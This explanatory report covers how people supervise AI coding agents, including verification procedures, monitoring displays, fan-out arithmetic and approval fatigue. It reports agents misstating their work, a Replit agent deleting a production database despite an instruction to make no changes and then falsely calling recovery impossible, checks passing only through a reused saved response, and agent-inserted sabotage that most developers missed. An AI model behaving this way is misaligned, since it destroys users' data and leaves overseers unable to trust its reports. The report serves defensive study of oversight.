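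*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,623 descriptions of failures from Reddit posts by people who had delegated work to agents. In 679 of them, the agent had misstated what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. People post about unusual and annoying experiences, so these numbers can't show how common the problem is. In the paper's survey of 73 experienced users, respondents rated this failure as more severe and harder to notice than most others, though only 14 to 17 people rated each type. Users often responded to misleading accounts by checking the work by hand. One routinely reviewed the changed lines before saving them to the project's history, instead of relying on the agent's summary.

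### The Replit deletion

An agent's false statement can also make things look worse than they are. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with an AI agent on Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. The agent deleted the production database even though Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

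Lemkin posted on X at the time that the agent admitted the deletion and then wrote that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep development and production databases separate.

The agent's confession was true, but the same message made a false claim about recovery. Admitting a serious fault probably makes readers more likely to believe the rest of a message, because the writer seems to have stopped making excuses. If Lemkin had believed the false claim, he might have started rebuilding the records by hand, as PocketOS's customers later had to do with their bookings.

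The action log could have confirmed the deletion, but not whether a rollback would work, because that depended on Replit's platform, not on the agent's actions. The only ways to find out were to read the documentation, ask Replit's staff or try it. Mittal and colleagues found milder mistakes of the same kind. For example, one agent wrote that it could not send email, although it was connected to Gmail. When an agent reports that something is impossible, the supervisor should treat this as a claim to test. If the test is risky, as a database recovery can be, the supervisor should first copy whatever data remains.

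### A procedure for checking a report

Suppose the agent that was moving customer records to a new database reports: "I copied all 48,000 records and the validation tests pass. I changed only the copying script. The old database is safe to delete." The supervisor is about to approve an irreversible deletion based only on this report.

The supervisor first splits the report into claims that could each be true or false separately, which takes little time if a typical report has about four. It helps to mark whether each claim describes an action or a result. An action should have its own entry in the log, but the reliability of a reported result depends on the later action that tested it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that about a third of claims described results, some of which had not been tested. One agent reported that all tests passed when its log showed only text searches through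 the test files.

The supervisor then matches each claim with the evidence that could show it to be false.

| Claim | Evidence to look at | What would show a problem |
|---|---|---|
| "I copied all 48,000 records" | A fresh count in both databases, and a comparison of some records | The totals differ, or the agent counted files |
| "The validation tests pass" | The logged command, its unfiltered output and the time of the last change | The tests ran before the last change, or a filter hid the failures |
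| "I changed only the copying script" | A file difference, which lists every changed line | Lines have changed in other files |
| "The old database is safe to delete" | A list of what "safe" requires, with a test of each item | A billing program still reads the old database, or nobody has restored a backup |

The log is usually the quickest source for what the agent did, and the file diff is better for what it changed in the code. Neither shows that the result works now, so the supervisor should test very important claims afresh. In each case, the supervisor should check that the evidence concerns the right version in the right place. The health check that Yang and colleagues describe did run and succeed, but it would have misled anyone who did not read which version it named.

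Even if every claim passes, the supervisor has learned nothing about what the agent left out. The last step is therefore to ask the agent about failures and workarounds:

- Which commands failed, and what did you do after each one?
- What did you skip, switch off or replace with a stand-in?
- Where did you depart from the plan?
- What have you not tested?

Reasonable evidence suggests that agents can answer questions like these. When Xu and colleagues put their questions directly to the agents that had done the work, the agents scored 93.6%. But those questions were precise and written by a model that had seen the full record, and a supervisor often doesn't know enough to ask them. More general requests may achieve less, since a large gap remained even after the agents were told to assess the remaining risk.

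A supervisor can make the questions more precise by first searching the log for error messages, repeated commands and files that the agent changed back. One agent in the same study temporarily put back the original versions of two files to compare test results, but the command crashed before any test ran. The agent later restored its changes and repeated the comparison successfully, and its reports contained only the final results. Nothing was wrong by then, but a supervisor who saw the crash in the log would have had good reason to ask whether the agent had restored its changes to both files.

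The agent's answers are new claims, and the important ones need the same check as the original report. It is also better to ask questions before the software compacts the agent's record or the session ends, because the agent may lack the details afterwards.

Supervisors don't need to do all this for every report. Yang and colleagues recommend checking in more depth when more depends on the claim, so a supervisor can put off checking the number of to-do items but not a claim that something is "safe to delete". They also found that after users challenged a false claim, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took under six minutes. None of these studies timed routine checks, so it is unclear how much work checking would save a supervisor overall.

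Asking for a better report can shorten the check. Yang and colleagues suggest that each claimed result should come with the version it applies to, the test conditions, the supporting record and whatever remains untested. For a plug-in that an agent had tested only with a simulated program, they propose writing "Startup in OpenCode remains to be checked" rather than saying that it should start normally. Better reports need not be longer. In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues had a model use the full record to rewrite reports at roughly their original length, and readers' scores rose from 67% to about 75%. A supervisor who gives an agent only a short instruction should probably expect a smaller gain, because the rewriting model had more help.

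### How much of the check software can do

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra for the part of the procedure that compares claims with the record. It takes a report and the record of the work before it, picks out the checkable claims, and labels each one faithful or unfaithful, with evidence and reasons. The team compared FaithDetector with the same model given the record and simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

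FaithDetector's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the simple request. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports, and about 484 of the claims were unfaithful.

| | Unfaithful claims caught | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Simple request | 289 | 195 | 78 |

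FaithDetector can save a supervisor a lot of reading, but it missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. If each miss was in a different report, about 15% of the reports contained a missed claim. It caught an agent that had reported a list with "infinite scroll" when the code used a "Load more" button. It also raised a false alarm about a standard installation command that normally creates a certain file, because nobody had confirmed afterwards that the file existed. A supervisor can dismiss an alarm like that in seconds, so a few more of them would be acceptable if it meant fewer misses.

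FaithDetector checks the claims in a report, so it cannot catch an obstacle that the agent never mentioned. It also depends on the record, which could not have shown whether Replit's rollback would work. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. They have not tested the detector on private company projects or measured whether it changes anyone's decisions.

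An automated checker can also be much less accurate than this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used an older and smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules could not place. In a sample of 99 claims, hand coding found 63 unsupported, but the model had judged 37 of those to be supported. They therefore drew no conclusions from its verdicts. A supervisor who wants to rely on a checker can run a smaller version of this test by checking a few dozen claims by hand, including some known to be false, before looking at the checker's verdicts.

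## Choosing what a monitoring display shows

An agent may work for hours before it writes a report that its supervisor can check. Until then, the supervisor's beliefs depend mostly on a display. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an adult reads about five. Nobody can read everything that even one agent writes at that speed. Every display therefore leaves out most of the work, and what it shows determines which of the supervisor's beliefs stay up to date.

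### What current displays offer

GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes a live log of the company's agent's reasoning and tool use, along with the number of tokens used and the length of the session. Agents on Google's Antigravity platform produce plans, task lists, screenshots and browser recordings. OpenAI's *Review* documents a pane that shows which lines of a project's files have changed. Anthropic's *Agent view* documents a status board for the coding agent Claude Code, with one row for each agent the supervisor has sent to work in the background.

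| Feature | Beliefs it can update | Beliefs it cannot update |
|---|---|---|
| Live log | What the agent has just tried, and with which tool | What the agent never looked at |
| Plan or task list | What the agent intends to do, and which steps it has marked as done | Whether those steps worked, and what it did outside the plan |
| Status board | Which agents are working, waiting or finished | Whether a working agent is doing the right thing |
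| File difference | Which lines of the project have changed | What has changed elsewhere, such as in a database or a mailbox |
| Counts of tokens, minutes or failed checks | Whether the agent is running up an unusual bill or failing a known test | Whether the work is what the supervisor asked for |

Some details of these products could give a supervisor a false belief. On Anthropic's board, the "Completed" group contains agents that finished, agents that failed and agents that somebody stopped. "Ready for review" can include code that is failing its automatic checks. Icons and colours separate these cases, but a supervisor who reads only the headings will miss the difference. Sub-agents don't get their own rows. The time at the end of each row counts from the start of the session, so the supervisor has to open another panel to see how long an agent has been waiting for an answer.

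The board's one-line summaries also come from the agent. While an agent works, its row shows text from its recent output, updated at most once every 15 seconds. A small language model rewrites the line when the agent finishes a turn, and every few minutes during a long one. These updates keep the summaries recent, but they can still be wrong.

None of the features in the table shows the rules the agent is working under. According to Anthropic, a session's row shows its name, current activity, age, a status icon and a link to any proposed code change. That list doesn't include the permission mode, even though an agent's starting mode depends on how the supervisor opened the board. A copied session also inherits any "don't ask again" permissions from the original.

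OpenAI's pane is closer to a measurement, because it reads the state of the project's files instead of the agent's account of them. But it shows everybody's changes, including the supervisor's own, so the supervisor can't tell from it whether the agent made a particular edit. By default it focuses on changes that nobody has yet committed (saved to the project's history). A supervisor whose agent commits its own work would presumably have to switch to a wider view to see that work.

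Google advises Antigravity users to "Verify with Artifacts, not logs", because scrolling through raw tool calls is tedious. Among these artifacts, a browser recording shows a program running, whereas a task list contains only what the agent wrote. But the agent also makes the recording, so it may record the page that works and leave out the one that doesn't.

### Long traces and shorter ones

The interface in the pizza and aquarium study combined several of these features, showing the twelve participants a plan, a text trace of every step, screenshots and a live view of the browser. In a third task, they asked the agent for all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website, and five of the ten completed attempts were wrong. Usually the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetizer section, although its heading was visible. The trace was little help because it listed only the actions the agent took,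 so it didn't show that the agent had failed to scroll.

The aquarium errand went worse, with ten wrong answers in twelve attempts. In six of them the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues heard many complaints that the trace was long and repetitive. One participant said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back".

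The researchers then tested three shorter displays with twelve people, eight of whom had taken part before. Participants looked at finished web tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A short text summary linked its statements to screenshots. A checklist set out what a correct answer required and which assumptions the agent had made. The full trace was available beside each display.

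| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with links | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from how hard the errors were to spot. Still, participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the process looked reasonable or that they would have done it the same way. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and then compared prices without showing that it read the wrong price.

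Participants ranked the original trace last for overall preference, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first. Participants evidently recognised that the detail was useful but didn't want to read it.

For the last study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

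Participants made 35 correct judgements out of 48 with the original display and 37 with the new one. The subgroup averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The improvement came entirely from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the original display and none with the new one.

When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. This difference is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval includes zero. More worryingly, people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one. The interval for this difference only just excludes zero.

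The ticks on the checklist may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own trace, and if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, they gave it a green tick. The display therefore made the agent's claim look like a test result. One participant said of the tick, "It just seems like it's 100% confident".

Employees of a large technology firm filled all 36 participant slots in these studies. Everyone in the last two studies reviewed work that had already ended. Participants in the final study could also redo the task in a browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays. Nobody measured whether the extra confidence leads to worse decisions in ordinary work.

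### A dashboard for several agents

Keeping track of several unfinished tasks is different from reviewing a finished one. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* presents its board as a remedy for "an overloaded mental ledger of what you need to tackle next". The fourteen developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed in June 2026 had that problem. Most worked with two to four agents at a time. Ten arranged their windows to see every agent at a glance, but they still missed signals when they turned away, most often errors and questions from an agent. An agent could therefore sit idle until its supervisor happened to look.

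Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to address this. Before the agents start, its planning tool flags tasks that depend on each other or would change the same file. While the agents work, a run log keeps the raw records, a medium-length account of each session and a brief summary. A dashboard shows one card per task, which is blue while the agent works and green when it reports finishing. If the agent needs an answer, the card turns yellow, blinks and displays the question.

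In August 2026, sixteen developers each had 20 minutes to complete six tickets (small programming tasks) with ParallelPilot and 20 minutes to complete six comparable tickets with an ordinary coding assistant. The order varied between participants.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | Yes |
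| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 | Yes |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 | Yes |
| Knew what each agent was working on (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.06 | Narrowly not, after correction for multiple tests |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 | No |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 | No |

The 63% rise in tickets per minute is large, and the researchers checked recordings and code to confirm that the tickets corresponded to real changes. But neither condition required participants to review code, manage proposed changes or merge them into the project. Developers ordinarily have to do these things before accepting a ticket, and would find some of the mistakes in the process. The result therefore can't show how much faster a team would produce usable work.

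It also isn't clear that the dashboard made participants faster. They first watched a video on organising parallel work, then used all the parts of ParallelPilot together. In an exploratory analysis, participants who reported better coordination tended to show larger gains in tickets finished, while those who reported better monitoring tended to show larger gains in how efficient they felt. This would fit the planning tool saving time and the dashboard mostly making the work feel easier, but sixteen participants are too few to settle it.

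The awareness scores are self-ratings, and the meta-analysis Endsley cites found self-ratings to be a poor guide to actual awareness. People can probably judge accurately whether they noticed a blinking yellow card. It is harder for them to judge whether they have a "clear picture of overall progress", because someone with a clear but mistaken picture would give the same answer as someone with a correct one.

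Two participants said that switching between agents to check on them had refreshed their memory of what each one was doing, and that the dashboard removed the need to switch. Another described the loss as "giving up my internal representation". A fourth said they became less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. When asked which set-up made it easier to verify the agents' output, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary assistant.

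This helps explain why supervisors' awareness rose but their control did not. A yellow card can direct a supervisor to the right agent, but deciding what to tell that agent requires knowing the code, and supervisors used to get some of that knowledge from the tedious checking. The controls can also be confusing. When a supervisor redirects a running agent on GitHub, the agent acts on the message only after its current tool call ends. On Anthropic's board, a reply of exactly "/stop" halts an agent immediately, whereas "please stop" would join a queue of messages. A display that showed "message waiting" until the agent had read the message would at least keep the supervisor from thinking the instruction had already taken effect.

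### Finding an answer and knowing what to ask

A good display helps someone who already has a question find the answer faster. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that separates an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, and shows on a timeline how the agent spent its time. Eight participants answered written questions about finished runs, such as which files the agent had produced. They took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard that came with the agent.

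Participants were 93% accurate with AgentGUI and 80% accurate with the older dashboard. One participant scored 50% with the older dashboard, and without that session its average would have been about 84%. Participants received guidance on where to find the relevant information. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether AgentGUI helped people steer a running agent.

A supervisor of the aquarium agent had no such list of questions. Most people could probably have used the trace to tell whether the agent found the child's price or estimated it, but the display would have needed to prompt them to check.

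*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. One of its three test sets uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had decided. The model saw only the part of the session before the objection and had to pick out, with evidence, the decision the user should confirm. In one example, an agent cleaning up old sessions was about to delete data the user wanted to keep.

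The researchers compared plain transcripts with transcripts in which software, without using a language model, had grouped each request with the actions and responses that followed from it. Grouping helped all eight models find relevant evidence. Even so, the two best models identified at least one correct piece of evidence in only 61% of sessions. For three models tested on plain transcripts, the average fell from 67% on the shortest third of sessions to 42% on the longest third, where a supervisor would most want help. Grouping raised the average for the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

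False alarms are the other difficulty. In a separate test, the model GLM-5.3 with grouped transcripts flagged 54% of sessions that contained a decision worth confirming and 16% of those that didn't. If 10 of every 100 sessions contained such a decision, the supervisor would get about 20 alerts, about 5 of them genuine, and no alert for the other 5 sessions. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with such a decision but also 84% of those without one, so its alerts would do little to narrow down which sessions to check.

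These figures are scores for models, and no supervisors used the display in the tests. Sun and colleagues also built their method into Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one, a connection to an outside service passed its check only because the program reused a saved response. Codex disclosed the problem in all five tasks with the extra review and in none without it. The tasks were adapted from known failures, so they show what the review can catch but not how often it would interrupt a supervisor unnecessarily.

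### What to put on the screen

A designer who shows the agent's process has to allow for how persuasive a sensible-looking plan can be. The checklist exposed wrong answers better than the flowchart did, which is some reason to start from the outcome when the work is finished. But several participants found the checklist hard to interpret without knowing how the agent had reached its answer, and they went back to the original trace more often than with the other displays. A good display for finished work is probably a list of requirements, each linked to the step that was supposed to meet it. GitHub's *A mission control to assign, steer, and track Copilot coding agent tasks* (2025) describes something similar, with the log next to the changed files. If a running agent can delete data, the display also has to show its next action, because the supervisor would see the outcome too late to prevent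 a deletion.

A supervisor can use summaries to decide which agent to look at and detail to check whether its work is right. GitHub's logs now group similar tool calls to reduce noise (*Introducing the Agents tab in your repository*, 2026). That makes a log easier to follow, but if the groups are too broad, they could hide one deletion among twenty harmless file commands. Long and colleagues suggest setting the level of detail by task, since changing a database's structure deserves more attention than correcting a typo in code. By the same reasoning, a display can vary the detail by action, collapsing file searches while still showing every irreversible command in full.

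Showing only changes saves even more reading. Participants in the pizza study asked for this when an agent revised its plan, so that they wouldn't have to compare the two versions themselves. But the supervisor has to know what the changes are being compared with. OpenAI's pane can show just the agent's last turn, which suits someone who reviewed the turn before it, but someone who has been away for three turns would miss two of them. A display of changes also doesn't show when the agent has skipped a necessary step. A list of requirements can reveal the omission, but only if someone included the requirement the agent missed.

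The most important choice is whether to show what the agent says or what has been measured, and current displays often mix the two without labeling them. In an experiment on automatic auditing, Zhao and colleagues asked a small model to produce 15 files. Some never appeared, probably because the model tried to save them to a location that its software environment blocked. A larger model then compared the folder with the task and prompted the small one to fix what was missing. The completion rate rose from 44% to 78% over 50 runs. A display based only on the small model's account could not be relied on to reveal the missing files.

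Measurements can also miss changes that a supervisor needs to know about. For another of their test sets, Sun and colleagues made 500 changes to documented behaviour in working programs, such as replacing an exact comparison of answers with a looser comparison of meaning, and all the existing tests still passed. A panel showing "all tests passed" would have been accurate for each change, but it would not have shown the supervisor that the program now behaved differently.

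Applied to the agent that moves customer records between databases, these choices might lead to a short display:

- The number of records in each database, counted by the databases themselves, with the time of the count
- Every deletion or change to live data, shown in full
- The assumptions the agent has made, with the alternative it rejected
- The current permission mode, read from the software
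- The agent's latest summary, labelled as the agent's own

Nobody has tested this layout. Its main advantage is that a supervisor can see at a glance which lines would still be correct if the agent were mistaken.

### Whether better displays will be enough

One argument for better displays is that supervisors can't act on what they don't see. Agents waited for answers because their questions were hidden in a terminal window, and people missed an estimated ticket price because it was in the middle of a long trace. Designers can fix both problems. These interfaces are also early attempts, and the studies are small. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' final study, the confidence interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study could have missed a real improvement. ParallelPilot's effect on perceived control is similarly uncertain.

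However, the studies found improvement mainly in speed and awareness, and much less in judgement. The checklist did not change how many wrong answers people caught, and it made them more confident in the ones they missed. Some developers had kept their mental models up to date by doing the bookkeeping that ParallelPilot took over. Showing the right information may not be enough either. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings on screen, 56% accepted the malicious code.

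These results give good support for using displays to show status, such as which agent has stopped or is waiting for an answer, and to look up known facts, but only weak support for using them to judge whether the work is correct. If a display copies a false tick from the agent, changing the layout won't correct it, and a measurement that doesn't depend on the agent's account would help more. The evidence is thinnest for agents that could do irreversible harm, because none of these experiments measured whether a display helped people stop one in time.

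A supervisor can therefore reasonably use a status board to avoid leaving agents idle, but should still check the work just as much when the board looks orderly. ParallelPilot's users expected to be comfortable supervising four agents with it and two to three without it. The experiment did not test whether they would notice a mistake made by the fourth agent.

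## Deciding when to look and how many agents to supervise

Even with a good display, a supervisor's picture of an agent dates from the last time they looked at it. Someone with three agents running and a meeting to attend has to decide how often to check each one and whether three is too many. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes overseeing agents as allocating attention, whereas overseeing older software mostly meant giving it commands. Simple arithmetic helps with the allocation, although supervisors usually have to estimate the inputs.

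### How quickly a picture goes out of date

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose important changes happen at random at an average rate r, and the supervisor looks every T minutes and learns about everything that has changed. The chance that nothing has changed t minutes after a look is e^(−rt). Averaging the chance of at least one change over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the supervisor's picture is outdated:

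Outdated share = 1 − (1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ (rT)

With one important change every ten minutes on average, r is 0.1 per minute.

| Time between looks | Share of time the picture is outdated | Chance that it is outdated just before the next look | Average delay in learning of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 21% | 39% | 2.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 63% | 5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 68% | 95% | 15 minutes |

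The supervisor would have to look about once a minute to get the outdated share down to 5%. Even with the five-minute interval, supervising four agents takes 48 minutes of every hour if each look takes one minute, and the supervisor's picture of each agent is still outdated about a fifth of the time.

Real changes often come in bursts. An agent may read files for twenty minutes and then edit thirty of them in one minute. Supervisors can also predict some changes, so a person who expects the agent to finish copying by three o'clock may be right without looking. But looking doesn't always correct a false belief, because the screen may show wrong information.

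The most serious omission is that the model treats all important changes alike. A supervisor who takes ten minutes to notice that an agent has finished loses ten minutes of work, but one who takes ten minutes to notice that an agent is emailing customers could lose a lot more.

### How many agents one person can serve

Robotics researchers have studied a similar problem for more than twenty years. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as an estimate of how many robots one person can operate effectively at once. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time a person must then spend on it. One robot therefore takes up IE ÷ (IE + NT) of the person's time, and fan-out is the inverse of that fraction:

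Fan-out = (IE + NT) ÷ IE = NT ÷ IE + 1

Suppose an AI agent can safely work alone for 15 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. Fan-out is 15 ÷ 5 + 1, or 4. The supervisor spends 5 minutes with each agent in turn and gets back to the first just as its 15 minutes run out.

This supervisor is never late and never has to stop and remember what an agent was doing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people supervising drones, correct the formula by adding waiting time (WT) to interaction time (IT):

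Fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

Waiting time is the time a machine spends in a queue while the person deals with another one, plus the time it takes the person to notice that the machine needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell count the time the person takes to recover the right mental model as part of interaction time.

If each visit to an agent requires three more minutes of catching up, interaction time rises from 5 minutes to 8, and fan-out falls to 15 ÷ 8 + 1, or about 2.9, so the supervisor can fully serve only two agents. With three, a round of visits takes 24 minutes, but each agent needs a visit every 23 minutes, so each would work alone for a minute longer than is safe. If the supervisor also takes four minutes to notice that an agent needs them, fan-out drops to 15 ÷ 12 + 1, or 2.25.

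Even two agents take up 16 of every 23 minutes, about 70% of the supervisor's time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waiting times in an experiment with twelve people, mostly student officers or serving military personnel. Each supervised four simulated drones on two half-hour bombing missions. Participants took an average of 82 seconds to deal with a drone's problem after selecting the drone. A drone in the queue waited 35 seconds on average, but one whose problem the participant had not noticed waited 264 seconds. Including the waiting times in the calculation lowered the predicted fan-out on the harder mission by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much help the software gave.

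The missions ran several times faster than real time, so the number of seconds doesn't carry over to other work. Only three people used each version of the software, and the delays varied widely. The formula is also rather harsh, because it counts a machine's time in the queue against the person even though they are busy with another machine. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a cautious upper limit, not an accurate prediction. They counted the time that problems went unnoticed only when the participant was doing nothing else, which is fairer.

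Neglect time needs a stricter definition for AI agents. Olsen and Goodrich's simplest robot stops when it meets an obstacle, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on for hours. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot can appear to be approaching its target while entering a dead end. A supervisor who measures neglect time by how long an agent works before asking a question will therefore overestimate how long the agent can safely be left alone.

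Interaction time is hard to measure too, since most of it is thinking. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, measure the other quantities and calculate it from the formula. A supervisor could do the same by starting more agents than they can handle and counting, every few minutes, how many are making useful progress. If the average is 2.5 and each agent can work alone for 15 minutes, a visit actually takes 15 ÷ (2.5 − 1), or 10 minutes.

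The formula also assumes that each added machine always has something useful to do. Olsen and Goodrich point out that robots can get in each other's way, and so can agents editing the same files. Running more agents gives the supervisor more to remember, which makes each visit longer.

### Looking on a schedule or waiting to be called

A supervisor can wait for an alert or an approval prompt instead of checking at set times. Alerts spare the supervisor checks that would have found nothing, and they address the longest delay in the drone experiment, which came from people not noticing a problem. ParallelPilot's blinking cards helped developers in the same way. An approval prompt also makes the agent wait for an answer, so if the supervisor is away, the action is delayed rather than taken without them.

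Alerts cover only the events that a designer expected. One version of the drone software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the person vetoed the action within 30 seconds. A box on the screen alerted the person to each of these actions, but not when a drone's route became unsafe or its plan needed to change. Predicted capacity still fell by 36% in this version, because people were slow to notice that a drone needed them.

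Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended ways to avoid them. Participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones, and drones on the harder mission waited longer in the queue than with two of the other three versions. An alert takes attention away from everything else. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots*, warn that attending to the urgent task too late can be catastrophic, and they seek ways to compute where the operator should look. A list of agents ordered by when they requested attention doesn't show where to look, because the most dangerous agent may not have sent a request.

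Scheduled checks can catch problems that no alert covers, including a failure of the alert system itself, like the one at FirstEnergy. But most checks find nothing wrong, and people who keep finding nothing tend to check less carefully.

Psychologists call this complacency. In the classic experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system watched the gauges for faults. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at catching faults it missed. When watching the gauges was their only task, people did well whatever the system's reliability. A supervisor who does other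 work while overseeing an agent that has behaved the same way all week is in the same position as the volunteers who did worst.

Supervisors can become complacent even without a heavy workload. Cummings and Mitchell note that people with too little to do can lose awareness from boredom, so running fewer agents won't necessarily make a supervisor more alert.

Looking less often at a reliable agent can still be sensible, since it frees time for a less reliable one. But reliability is only a measure of how often an agent is likely to fail, and a supervisor also has to consider how much damage one failure could do. A month without trouble is some reason to stop reading every file edit, but a much weaker reason to stop checking deletions.

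### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts may not prevent complacency, even though they force the supervisor to respond. People who see a lot of them may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

The largest set of figures on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. That alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they are evidently willing to refuse when a question engages them. (Rejecting a plan may only mean preferring another approach, so it isn't the same as spotting a danger.)

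Anthropic also tested people's attention directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. In a setting called auto mode, an automatic classifier checks commands in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed.

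Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain only part of this drop. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. Showing fewer prompts would probably help, but these figures suggest that the remaining prompts still wouldn't be a reliable safeguard.

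The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so a developer guarding a live database might do better. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature of its own product. Its comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

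Permission prompts can also push people into looser settings. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions through which an agent can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Requiring approval for every action may therefore lead supervisors to turn the prompts off altogether.

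From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's paid plans began in auto mode unless the user had set a different default. Anthropic showed users a notice, but anyone who dismissed it without reading it may still believe the agent asks before each action.

Experienced users seem to move away from approving every step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

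That would be a reasonable strategy if they stepped in at the right moments, but the figures don't show whether they did. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's account of the study, adds that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may reflect users finding the setting they preferred.

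### How many agents people run

Most people run fewer agents than the formula allows. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* examined 30 days of activity in Claude Code and found that 84% of users ran only one or two agents at a time. The data cover only that product, so they would not include another company's agent running alongside it. The developers Long and colleagues interviewed mostly ran two to four agents, but the researchers were looking for people who work with several.

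Anthropic's own staff are well above this level. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive agents, which employees direct themselves, were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). The six-to-one figure excludes fully autonomous agents, as the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 notes in *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

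These ratios don't mean that a typical employee watches six agents at once, because agents can work through the night and a few heavy users can raise an average considerably. They also don't measure how well anybody supervises the agents. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week just to read everything their agents write.

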